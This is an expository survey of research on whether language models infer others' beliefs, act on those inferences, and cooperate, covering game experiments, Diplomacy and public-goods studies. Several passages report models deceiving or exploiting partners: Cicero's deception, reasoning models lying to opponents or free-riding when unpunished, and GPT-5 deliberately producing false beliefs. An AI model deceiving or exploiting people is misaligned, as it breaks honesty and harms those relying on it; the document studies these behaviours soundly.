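These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only match surface patterns. But tracking who knows what takes less than a causal model of behavior, which must also include desires and costs. GPT-4o's answers about beliefs carried over between the two worlds much better than its answers about desires did, so a model could be good at tracking knowledge without having a causal model of behavior. Hu, Sosa and Ullman add that looking inside a model can't settle the dispute by itself, because researchers still have to decide what would count as a belief.

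### Which criticisms matter for the agenda

The agenda's standard is adequate prediction by any method. A language model that predicts people well would therefore meet it, even if its method were unlike human reasoning or relied on learned associations. Researchers don't need to rule out learned associations as a simpler explanation before concluding that a model meets this standard.

This reply doesn't answer criticisms that bear on future predictions. A model that memorized the test, learned a giveaway in its wording, or assumes false beliefs everywhere will mispredict people in other situations. Muchovej's results also still matter, but as evidence about generalization rather than proof that something essential is missing. If a model's predictions change when a scenario uses films instead of fruit, a partner can't rely on them, regardless of how the model produced them.

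Auxiliary demands matter less to the agenda than to psychology. A scientist who wants to isolate belief reasoning should discount an error that comes from not understanding transparent plastic, but a person working with the model gets a wrong prediction whatever the cause. Hu, Sosa and Ullman similarly accept that the strictest tests may be appropriate for products that could harm their users. The agenda also requires agents to act on what they predict, and Riemer et al. (2025) object in *Position* that most of these tests leave this out.

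The provisional marks for belief reasoning stay at "partly met". GPT-4's result on Kosinski's stricter tasks holds up fairly well, because those tasks had true-belief controls, new stories and several questions about each scenario. GPT-5.5's result on FANToM also holds up fairly well, because small models can't pass that test by shortcuts and people have taken it too. GPT-5's perfect score on the standard Sally–Anne questions adds very little evidence, since a one-rule program could match it.

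## Testing whether language models act on what they infer

A model can predict another agent's move correctly and still fail to use the prediction when it chooses its own. Riemer et al. found this when they had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. When that move was rock, the models soon predicted it, but they kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

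Riemer et al. distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to another agent during an interaction by responding rationally to its behavior. A person who expects an opponent to play rock will normally play paper, so psychologists can test prediction in people and assume adaptation. Riemer et al. argue that researchers can't make the same assumption about language models. The two terms correspond closely to the scorecard's tests of prediction and use in action.

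### Measuring the gap

The literal measure compares the actions a model predicts with the actions its partner takes. In these experiments it is simply the share of moves predicted correctly. The functional measure is regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to its partner's actual policy. Over T rounds it is:

Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the agent earns in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. Dividing by T gives the regret per round. Riemer et al. also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best response to the model's predictions. This shows how much of the loss comes from bad predictions and how much from not using them.

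Suppose the partner always plays rock, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A model predicts rock 95% of the time but plays paper only half the time, splitting the rest evenly between rock and scissors. It earns:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25

The model could have earned 1 a round, so its regret is 0.75. If its wrong predictions are split evenly between paper and scissors, a player who followed all its predictions would earn 0.925 a round and have a regret of 0.075. Nine-tenths of the model's regret therefore comes from failing to act on good predictions.

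The real results were often worse. The table includes a simple learning program that records what each move has earned. Choosing at random gives a regret of 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
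| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Playing all three moves equally often is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, and it protects a player against any opponent. But against someone who always plays rock, it scores on average one point a round less than always playing paper.

Riemer et al. found the same gap in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Asking Mixtral to predict its partner's move before choosing its own didn't close the gap. Even when Riemer et al. told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to do in rock-paper-scissors, the model's regret was 0.24, three times that of the simple program, which learned only from experience.

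A player who already knows the partner's next move doesn't need theory of mind to respond to it, so the failure must have another cause. Riemer et al. suspect that the models struggle to reason over a long record of past rounds. Functional tests, like story questions, therefore also require abilities other than theory of mind.

### A reasoning model plays the same games

Riemer et al. also tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They paired it with partners that always made the same move and with partners that played in the style of tit-for-tat. Payoffs differ in size between games, so regrets are comparable only within a row.

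| Game | Partner | Simple program's regret | Reasoning model's regret | Reasoning model's correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Fixed | 0.08 | 0.07 | 64% |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Tit-for-tat | 0.22 | 0.91 | 39% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Fixed | 0.21 | 0.13 | 97% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Tit-for-tat | 0.47 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Fixed | 0.09 | 0.12 | 83% |
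| Prisoner's Dilemma | Tit-for-tat | 0.25 | 4.79 | 89% |

With fixed partners, the reasoning model did about as well as the simple program or better. It played rock-paper-scissors far better than it predicted its partner's moves, and following its predictions would have led to a regret of 0.54. Riemer et al. asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so the stated predictions may not reflect what the model relied on when it played. A model that answers questions about another agent poorly may therefore still act well.

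In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the model predicted 89% of the tit-for-tat partner's moves but still did very badly. Predicting such a partner's move in one round isn't enough, because the model's own choice in that round affects what the partner does in the next.

These results are from 2025 and mostly concern models that were already old. GPT-5 beat people at rock-paper-scissors in Sohail's experiment, so it would be wrong to say that today's best models can't learn to play paper.

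### Moldy chips and misplaced suits

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had reported a related gap two years earlier in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* They rewrote stories from ToMi so that the model had to decide whom to help. In one, Owen thinks a suit is in the cupboard, but Nathan has moved it to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon, so the model should tell Owen where it is. GPT-4 answered 93% of the original belief questions correctly but chose the right person to help only 50% of the time, where guessing would have scored 26%. For each story that human raters checked, at least 17 of the 20 agreed on the answer.

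GPT-4 did much better when Zhou and colleagues added a sentence saying where Owen would look. A general instruction to think ahead about the characters' likely problems, and then about which action would help, raised its score to 71%. The model could work out what Owen believed, but it often didn't unless something in the prompt led it to. Wagner and colleagues said most tests leave out this step of deciding to think about someone's mind.

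Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, studied the problem with 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of chips contains mold, and Mary carries the can to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions:

- Does Mary know about the mold?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The story never mentions what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to supply the fact that people can't see through the can. The table shows results for some of the 21 models in the ICLR 2026 version. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

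| Model | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Most of these models scored below chance on the judgment question, which suggests a consistent error. They judged Mary as if she knew about the mold. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its answer to the first question raised its behavior score to 96.9% and its judgment score to 84.1%. Asking it to think step by step helped much less, with scores of 77.2% and 39.4%.

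*SimpleToM* has no true-belief controls, because its main characters are always unaware of the important fact. The near-perfect scores in the mental-state column may therefore overstate the models' ability. The low scores on the other two questions are harder to dismiss.

Gu and colleagues call the second and third questions "applied" theory of mind, but the model only answers questions about Mary and takes no action itself. Under Riemer's definitions, predicting that she will pay is literal theory of mind. The results are therefore more relevant to the scorecard's prediction test than to whether models use their inferences when they act, and they are another reason to keep the prediction mark at "partly met".

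### Picking the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Google that does require a choice. Two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. They need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each copy to expect the other to choose it. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon, choosing from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each copy knows.

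| Condition | Expected word | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It has a connection to both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon can't guess "fabric" or see why "stitches" would stand out, so the tailor has to give way |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | The other words appeal only to someone with a particular job |

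The prompts also specify what each player knows about the other's knowledge. In the second condition, for example, the tailor knows that the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's job.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such pairs of jobs, with three conditions and three styles of prompt, for a total of 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. In the second, most of the other models did so only about 20–30% of the time. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time (1 in 16). The usual mistake was that the player who knew more didn't allow for the other's ignorance.

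The third condition was the hardest. Most models coordinated in 10–30% of games when the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that instruction. In many failed games, the models correctly described both players' knowledge in their written reasoning but still chose different words, which is direct evidence that they can infer what another player knows and fail to act on it.

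Gemini 3.1 Pro's success warrants some caution because the same model wrote the scenarios. If it used a word as a natural link between two jobs, its copies are likely to do the same. It also judged the models' reasoning, although that didn't affect which words matched. Each model played only with copies of itself, so shared habits could help it coordinate, just as private conventions help Hanabi agents in self-play. Rocca and colleagues had no human scores for comparison.

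The other 13 models were the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models with 1 billion to 31 billion parameters. The test therefore compares one frontier model with small and medium-sized ones. It gives little indication of how the best models from other companies would do.

### Ask, tell or pass

The test in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) links inference to action more clearly. The model plays a text game set in a room where people move objects between containers, leave and come back. At the end of each scenario, someone has to name what is in a particular container, and a right answer earns that person's team a point. Before then, the model can tell someone what is there or ask someone, either of which deducts half a point, or it can pass with no deduction.

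Suppose the model's teammate sees a ball go into a bag and then leaves the room. Someone moves the ball to a box and puts a banana in the bag. If the teammate has to name what is in the bag, the model loses half a point by telling them but gains a whole point when they answer correctly. If the teammate saw the swap, the model loses half a point by telling them and gains nothing. If an opponent has to answer, telling them the truth gives the other side a point.

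The scenarios include true beliefs as well as false ones, and always taking the same action scores no more than 50%. The model also has to distinguish helping a teammate from helping an opponent. Some scenarios test whether it recognizes that its own information may be out of date. If it has left the room while others stayed behind, it should ask its teammate.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, with and without written reasoning where possible. The results depended heavily on which of the two conditions applied:

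- Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The newest models reached human level at modeling other players, but no model did notably better than chance at recognizing its own ignorance.
- With reasoning, even older models did well at modeling others, several recent ones reached human level on their own ignorance, and the best were nearly perfect on every task.

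Reasoning helped models most in withholding information. Without reasoning, they tended to share it automatically, even if the listener already knew it or was an opponent. Some reasoning models also gave up half a point to lie to an opponent who would otherwise have answered correctly, which is an effective but uncooperative use of an inference about someone's belief.

Additional checks make it less likely that the models were following a superficial rule. Models without reasoning were largely unaffected when Ackerman added irrelevant events to the stories, but their scores fell when he added events that changed what a character knew or believed. The human comparison is weaker because it included only ten people, recruited through online AI alignment groups. Ackerman uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear and the tasks manageable.

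### Working together in a house

Each of Ackerman's scenarios ends with a single decision. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of two or more model-controlled agents on longer tasks in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has information the others lack and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. At the end, the agents answer questions about what their partners know, which gives a literal score for the same tasks.

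Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could complete it when everyone had all the private information, so the failures are less likely to be due to trouble moving around or handling objects.

On average, the seven models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly but completed a hard task in only about 5% of single attempts, which is a large gap. The headline result is that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts. Comparing that result with the 45% is less fair, because an agent with a 5% chance on each attempt would almost never succeed three times in a row.

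The next table gives single-attempt averages for the four models with complete runs.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

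On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The gap between inferring and acting appears consistently only on the hard tasks. All seven models also answered more belief questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so part of the larger gap may come from easier questions.

The low completion rates also result partly from how Juneja and colleagues made the tasks. A program wrote new tasks using earlier ones as examples, and for the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that current models had failed. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often models fail in general. Juneja and colleagues also describe 150 tasks in each set, but the percentages fit a smaller sample of 40 tasks with three attempts each.

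Juneja and colleagues examined 40 individual failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems with handling who knew what. In one, the only agent who knew the right table addressed its first message to an agent it couldn't reach, then sent something irrelevant to the partner it could reach. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to work in a room that the partner couldn't enter. A person who made these mistakes might still correctly answer questions about what everyone knew.

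### Interpreting a hint and playing the card

*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also compares inference with action, by having 14 models play Hanabi in teams of five. Whenever a player gave a hint, it recorded its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint, and the receiver recorded what it thought the hint meant. Another language model then scored how well these statements matched.

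Models that interpreted hints better also tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between game score and the ability to predict how the receiver would interpret a hint was lower, at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on models' ability to interpret partners rather than on deeper recursive beliefs. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a generally stronger model is likely to be better at both interpreting hints and playing cards.

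Some models interpret hints well but play poorly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.7 out of 100 for interpreting hints, close to the 84.5 of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. But Llama's game score was 7.2 out of 100, compared with 28.3 for QwQ. The best team, made up of copies of DeepSeek-R1, scored 30, equivalent to 7.5 of Hanabi's usual 25 points. Besides interpreting hints, a player has to remember earlier ones and judge when to take a risk.

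### Is the gap closing?

Reasoning has narrowed the gap in short tasks. Ackerman's results are the best evidence because he compared the same models with and without reasoning, used true-belief controls and scored actions. Riemer's results with a reasoning model also support this, at least with fixed partners. Newer models without written reasoning have also become better at Ackerman's tasks, so reasoning isn't the only cause.

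Progress is less steady than this suggests. On the behavior questions in *SimpleToM*, GPT-5 scored the same as Claude 3 Opus, a much older model that doesn't reason before answering. o1-preview did better than both, and better than the later o1, which gained only about a point when Gu and colleagues let it reason for longer. More reasoning doesn't help if the model never considers what the character knows. In one example, GPT-4o reasoned step by step about a snake in a toolbox and concluded that a neighbor would keep away, though the neighbor couldn't have known about the snake.

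Designers can build this missing step into an agent. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) has a language-model agent form explicit hypotheses about its co-players and use them to plan. Success by such an agent can count toward the scorecard, but success that depends on a tester's reminder of the relevant belief should not, since a real partner would rarely provide one. Building in the step may become less useful as reasoning models learn to form hypotheses unprompted.

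The gap remains widest in long tasks, where an agent must repeatedly decide what to say, to whom and when. *EnactToM* is the main evidence for this, but its hard tasks exaggerate how often models fail. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The scores in *EnactToM* may already be out of date, given how much changed between the models in Ackerman's study.

### The grade for use in action

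Language models get "partly met" for using beliefs in action, the same mark the Hanabi agents received for recursive beliefs. The main evidence in favor is from 2026. The best reasoning models in Ackerman's game, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the word game, and GPT-5 in Sohail's games chose well when the right choice depended on what another agent knew or was likely to do.

"Met" would be defensible for short games with clear rules, since separate groups have reported successes. The mark stays lower because Gemini 3.1 Pro needed prompting when neither player knew the other's job, and because the frontier models in *EnactToM* often failed to pass on information that a partner needed. A current model could earn "met" by coordinating reliably on long tasks with partners unlike itself, provided that models' failures were not the reason for choosing those tasks.

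## Checking whether better understanding leads to more cooperation

An agent that predicts another correctly, and acts on the prediction, may leave both of them better off or may just take more for itself. Dafoe and colleagues put understanding on their list because they expected it to help agents cooperate. The case for that rests on two premises:

1. An agent with a better model of others makes better choices for itself.
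2. When agents make better choices for themselves, they do better together.

Both premises hold in the game between Row and Column, who each do better once Row can see Column's payoffs. The first is generally plausible, as long as the agent uses its model. The second depends on the game and on what the agents care about.

### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The agenda contains a counterexample to the second premise. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. In a single round, a player earns 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

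Suppose Mia and Leo play exactly three rounds. If both play tit-for-tat and neither thinks about the end of the game, they cooperate throughout and get 3 each. Now suppose they learn more, one step at a time.

- Mia knows that round 3 is the last. Leo can't punish her afterwards, so she defects in that round. If Leo reasons the same way, they get 2 each.
- Mia also knows that Leo knows this. She expects him to defect in round 3 whatever she does, so she gains nothing by cooperating in round 2 and defects then too. If both do this, they get 1 each.
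- Mia also knows that Leo knows that she knows. She expects him to defect in rounds 2 and 3 regardless, so she defects from the start. If both do this, they get nothing.

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. According to Dafoe and colleagues, it prevents cooperation from the first round if the players' mutual knowledge of the game's length has at least as many levels as the game has rounds. With fewer levels, some cooperation can survive.

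The next table shows why a player would take each step anyway. It compares a pair of equally informed players with a pair in which one player has taken one more step than the other.

| Steps the partner has taken | Each player's total if both have taken them | Total for a player one step ahead | Partner's total in that case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

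Each step earns a player an extra half point until the partner catches up, which leaves both a full point worse off than before. The first premise is true at every stage, and the second is false. Mia and Leo understand each other perfectly by the end, but to do better they would need a binding promise or some concern for each other's payoff.

### An agent that works out whom to help

Understanding can still support cooperation if an agent uses it to decide whom to cooperate with. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent of this kind, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of:

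Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the agent's degree of belief that j values others in the same way. The agent cares about j's payoff as much as its own when Bᵢⱼ is 1 and ignores it when Bᵢⱼ is 0.

Suppose Bob can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3B to him, so he gives if B is above one third. He starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alice is a Reciprocator like him, a 25% chance that she is Selfish (cares only about her own payoff), and a 25% chance that she is Altruistic (cares equally about everyone's). Assume that players do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time.

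Alice has the first turn and keeps her money. A Reciprocator or an Altruistic player would have done that only by mistake, so the probability that she is a Reciprocator falls to:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 0.09

Bob now keeps his money too. But suppose Bob had gone first and had kept his money by mistake. If Alice is a Reciprocator, she will have concluded that he is probably selfish, so she is 95% likely to keep hers. The probability that she is a Reciprocator becomes:

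(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 0.66

Bob gives on his next turn, and the two can recover from his mistake. To do this, he needs a recursive belief, which is a belief about what Alice believes about him. Without it, he would mistake her justified retaliation for selfishness.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution, where types that earn more tend to spread through a population of ten. The players never faced the same decision twice, because the number of options and the payoffs kept changing. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times, but Selfish players did when there were fewer interactions. Reciprocators also succeeded when players never met the same partner again, if enough of their actions were visible to everyone. This success was less robust, because Selfish players took over once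 observers misperceived 7.5% of actions.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation among fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat broke down when more than 10% of actions were mistakes. Reciprocators still beat their rivals when mistakes were two to three times as common. Average payoffs were also higher wherever Reciprocators dominated, so their success didn't come from exploiting other players.

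This is a good test of joint benefit. An Altruistic player behaves like a Reciprocator that assumes everyone is a Reciprocator, and a Selfish player behaves like one that assumes nobody is. The Reciprocator differs from both because it learns which players are Reciprocators. The simulations also included exploitative partners, which most of the experiments in common-interest games lacked.

However, the Reciprocator's designers built in its concern for others, and it uses its understanding only to direct that concern toward suitable partners. A selfish agent that understood others equally well could cooperate until the last round and then defect, but the main simulations included no such player. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only the welfare of players it recognizes as its own type. They ran only simulations, so the results don't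 show that the agent would cooperate well with people.

### Cicero's victories in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances while each tries to win. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a system from Meta that could play the game with people. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program trained partly by reinforcement learning.

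Cicero used its conversations to infer other players' intentions and to try to influence them. Suppose Cicero is playing France, and the player in charge of England writes that she wants to attack Germany. Cicero treats the message as evidence about what she believes and intends, and the planning program chooses moves that take this into account. The language model then writes messages that serve the plan, for example by offering to support her attack.

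Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence for the first premise, in a setting much richer than a grid or a payoff matrix. It is little evidence for the second, because a high score doesn't show that Cicero's allies benefited from dealing with it.

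*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero could win most games, but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. According to the paper, mastery requires a system to keep its messages consistent with its actions and to discuss strategy and alliances as well as individual moves. The system must also use messages to persuade, negotiate and deceive, which people still did better than AI. Because mastery includes deception, a better Diplomacy player might be a worse partner. Deception is a normal part of the game, so Cicero's record is poor evidence of how it would treat people in a setting that rewarded honesty.

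### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest measured cooperation more directly. Smith and colleagues report that 25 teams submitted agents. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five agents did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally.

Before the contest, the organizers had labeled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required abilities such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. Persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the baseline. In the pub scenario, for example, friends with different favorite pubs have to agree on where to meet, and an agent that knows everyone's favorite still has to persuade them to agree on one. Understanding others may therefore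 produce few joint gains without the agenda's second capability, communication.

The scores reflect both agents' ability to cooperate and their inclination to do so. Smith and colleagues examined the records and found that some agents lost track of the task and some made selfish decisions. Better understanding might help with the first problem but could make a selfish agent more effective. The scores are also weak evidence about current systems, because every agent ran on Gemma 2, a model with only 9 billion parameters. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tailored the agents too closely to those scenarios.

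### Reasoning models in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. If four people play and the pot doubles, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the group gains a dollar overall but the contributor loses 50 cents.

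*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested four pairs of models on this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each pair, only one model reasoned before answering. The table gives the share of 100 single-round trials in which each model cooperated.

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public-goods game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
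| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair, though only slightly for Claude. The study's title refers to a similar result in people, who gave more in a public-goods game when they decided quickly. The agenda also cites the human study as evidence that deliberation can undermine cooperation, although researchers still debate how to interpret it.

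Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. All-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. As in the three-round game, the choice that earned a player more than its partners reduced the group's total earnings.

These results suggest that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of understanding other agents. A player in a single-round game doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do to see that keeping the money pays more. The models cooperated less because they gave more weight to their own payoff, which is a change in propensity. The method may have encouraged this. In one example where GPT-4o broke the decision into steps, the last step was to ensure its self-interest.

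Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep. The copies could choose between a group where members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
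| --- | --- | --- |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

One of o1-mini's explanations for giving nothing was that the others usually contributed around 10 tokens and nobody could punish it. The model used an observation about their behavior to take advantage of them.

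The payoffs complicate the conclusion that reasoning models did worse. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than o3-mini at low effort but earned less. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens a round that players in the group with sanctions would get if nobody contributed, rewarded or punished. Punishing costs one player a token and takes three from another, so high contributions are an imperfect measure of joint benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund this study, so it can claim some credit for documenting the problem.

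### Whether newer models behave the same way

Newer models differ in how they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The table shows three very different styles of play in games of cooperation, most of which had ten rounds.

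| Model | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | After the partner cooperates | After the partner defects | In round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

The prompts included the number of rounds. Under strict backward induction, a player defects in all ten, and of these models only GPT-5 Nano came close to doing so. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and then always defected, as if it had taken only the first of Mia's three steps. This is also the most profitable way to play against a tit-for-tat partner, and it shows good understanding used for self-interest.

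Claude Opus 4.6's results are harder to interpret. It cooperated in more than half of its final rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10–20% of theirs. It may be disposed to cooperate even when defecting would give it a higher payoff, or it may not have applied backward induction. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The differences between companies are also less certain than they look. The strongest models played only against fixed strategies, usually once in each condition, while the smaller ones also played against each other, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano faced different sets of opponents. Affonso describes a decline in cooperation across generations of OpenAI models, from 50.3% to 1.5%, but this compares the company's small models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

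*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports the view that newer reasoning models can be conditional cooperators. On average, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. So the 2025 results don't show that reasoning generally makes models free-ride. These models can adapt to a partner's behavior, which is a form of understanding, but whether they use that understanding for mutual gain seems to depend heavily on how their developers trained them.

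### Persuasion and coercion

Dafoe and colleagues warn that understanding a target's vulnerabilities helps with coercion, which they define as getting something from another through threats or force. They give similar warnings about the other capabilities they discuss. An agent that can tell honest messages from dishonest ones knows more about how to lie convincingly, and one that can make its promises credible can also make its threats credible. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises the same concern in its call for research on these capabilities.

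A recent experiment shows how closely the helpful and harmful uses are related. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally–Anne test, which asks what Sally believes. They gave a model a belief to produce in a character by moving objects and directing people between rooms. The model could give Sally a false belief about her marble by letting her see it in the basket, sending her away and then moving it. To give her a true belief, it had to make sure she was there for the move. Some tasks involved beliefs about another character's beliefs.

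GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, though its results varied more across settings than theirs did. The comparison is inexact because the 40 people used a click-and-drag interface and had to pass two easier tasks first. GPT-5 did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them, which adds to the evidence that some models can act on what they infer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when it had to act than when it answered questions.

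Both models and people had more trouble producing false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues consider this a positive sign for alignment. The result offers limited reassurance, because producing a false belief also requires controlling what someone sees, and a better planner may find that easy.

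The experiment measured only capability. The models produced false beliefs because the researchers told them to, so the results don't show that the models would deceive anyone unprompted. The same skill could help an assistant make sure its user knows that a friend's plane is likely to be late, or help a company keep journalists from learning about a product, to take two examples from Slater and colleagues. How a model uses the skill depends on its goals and on the person directing it.

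### The agenda's reply

In response to the worry about misuse, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to be beneficial overall. They give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition helps those who take part, so harm comes only from its effects on others. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both improve stay evenly matched. Third, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in biological and human history.

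The Reciprocator simulations support the hypothesis, since payoffs rose as the cooperative type spread. The LOLA opponent-shaping experiments also support it, since two LOLA agents did better than one LOLA agent paired with a naive learner. But these agents either had a built-in concern for others or played a game that rewarded reciprocity. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, spreading one component of cooperative competence, deeper knowledge of each other's beliefs, can make everyone worse off. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because players who were also better at making binding commitments could avoid this outcome.

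The claim that coercive skills cancel out is less convincing when people deal with machines, because it depends on both sides improving. In Slater's experiment, GPT-5 already outperformed people at producing beliefs in others. A person facing a more skillful machine may need rules or their own AI adviser to protect them.

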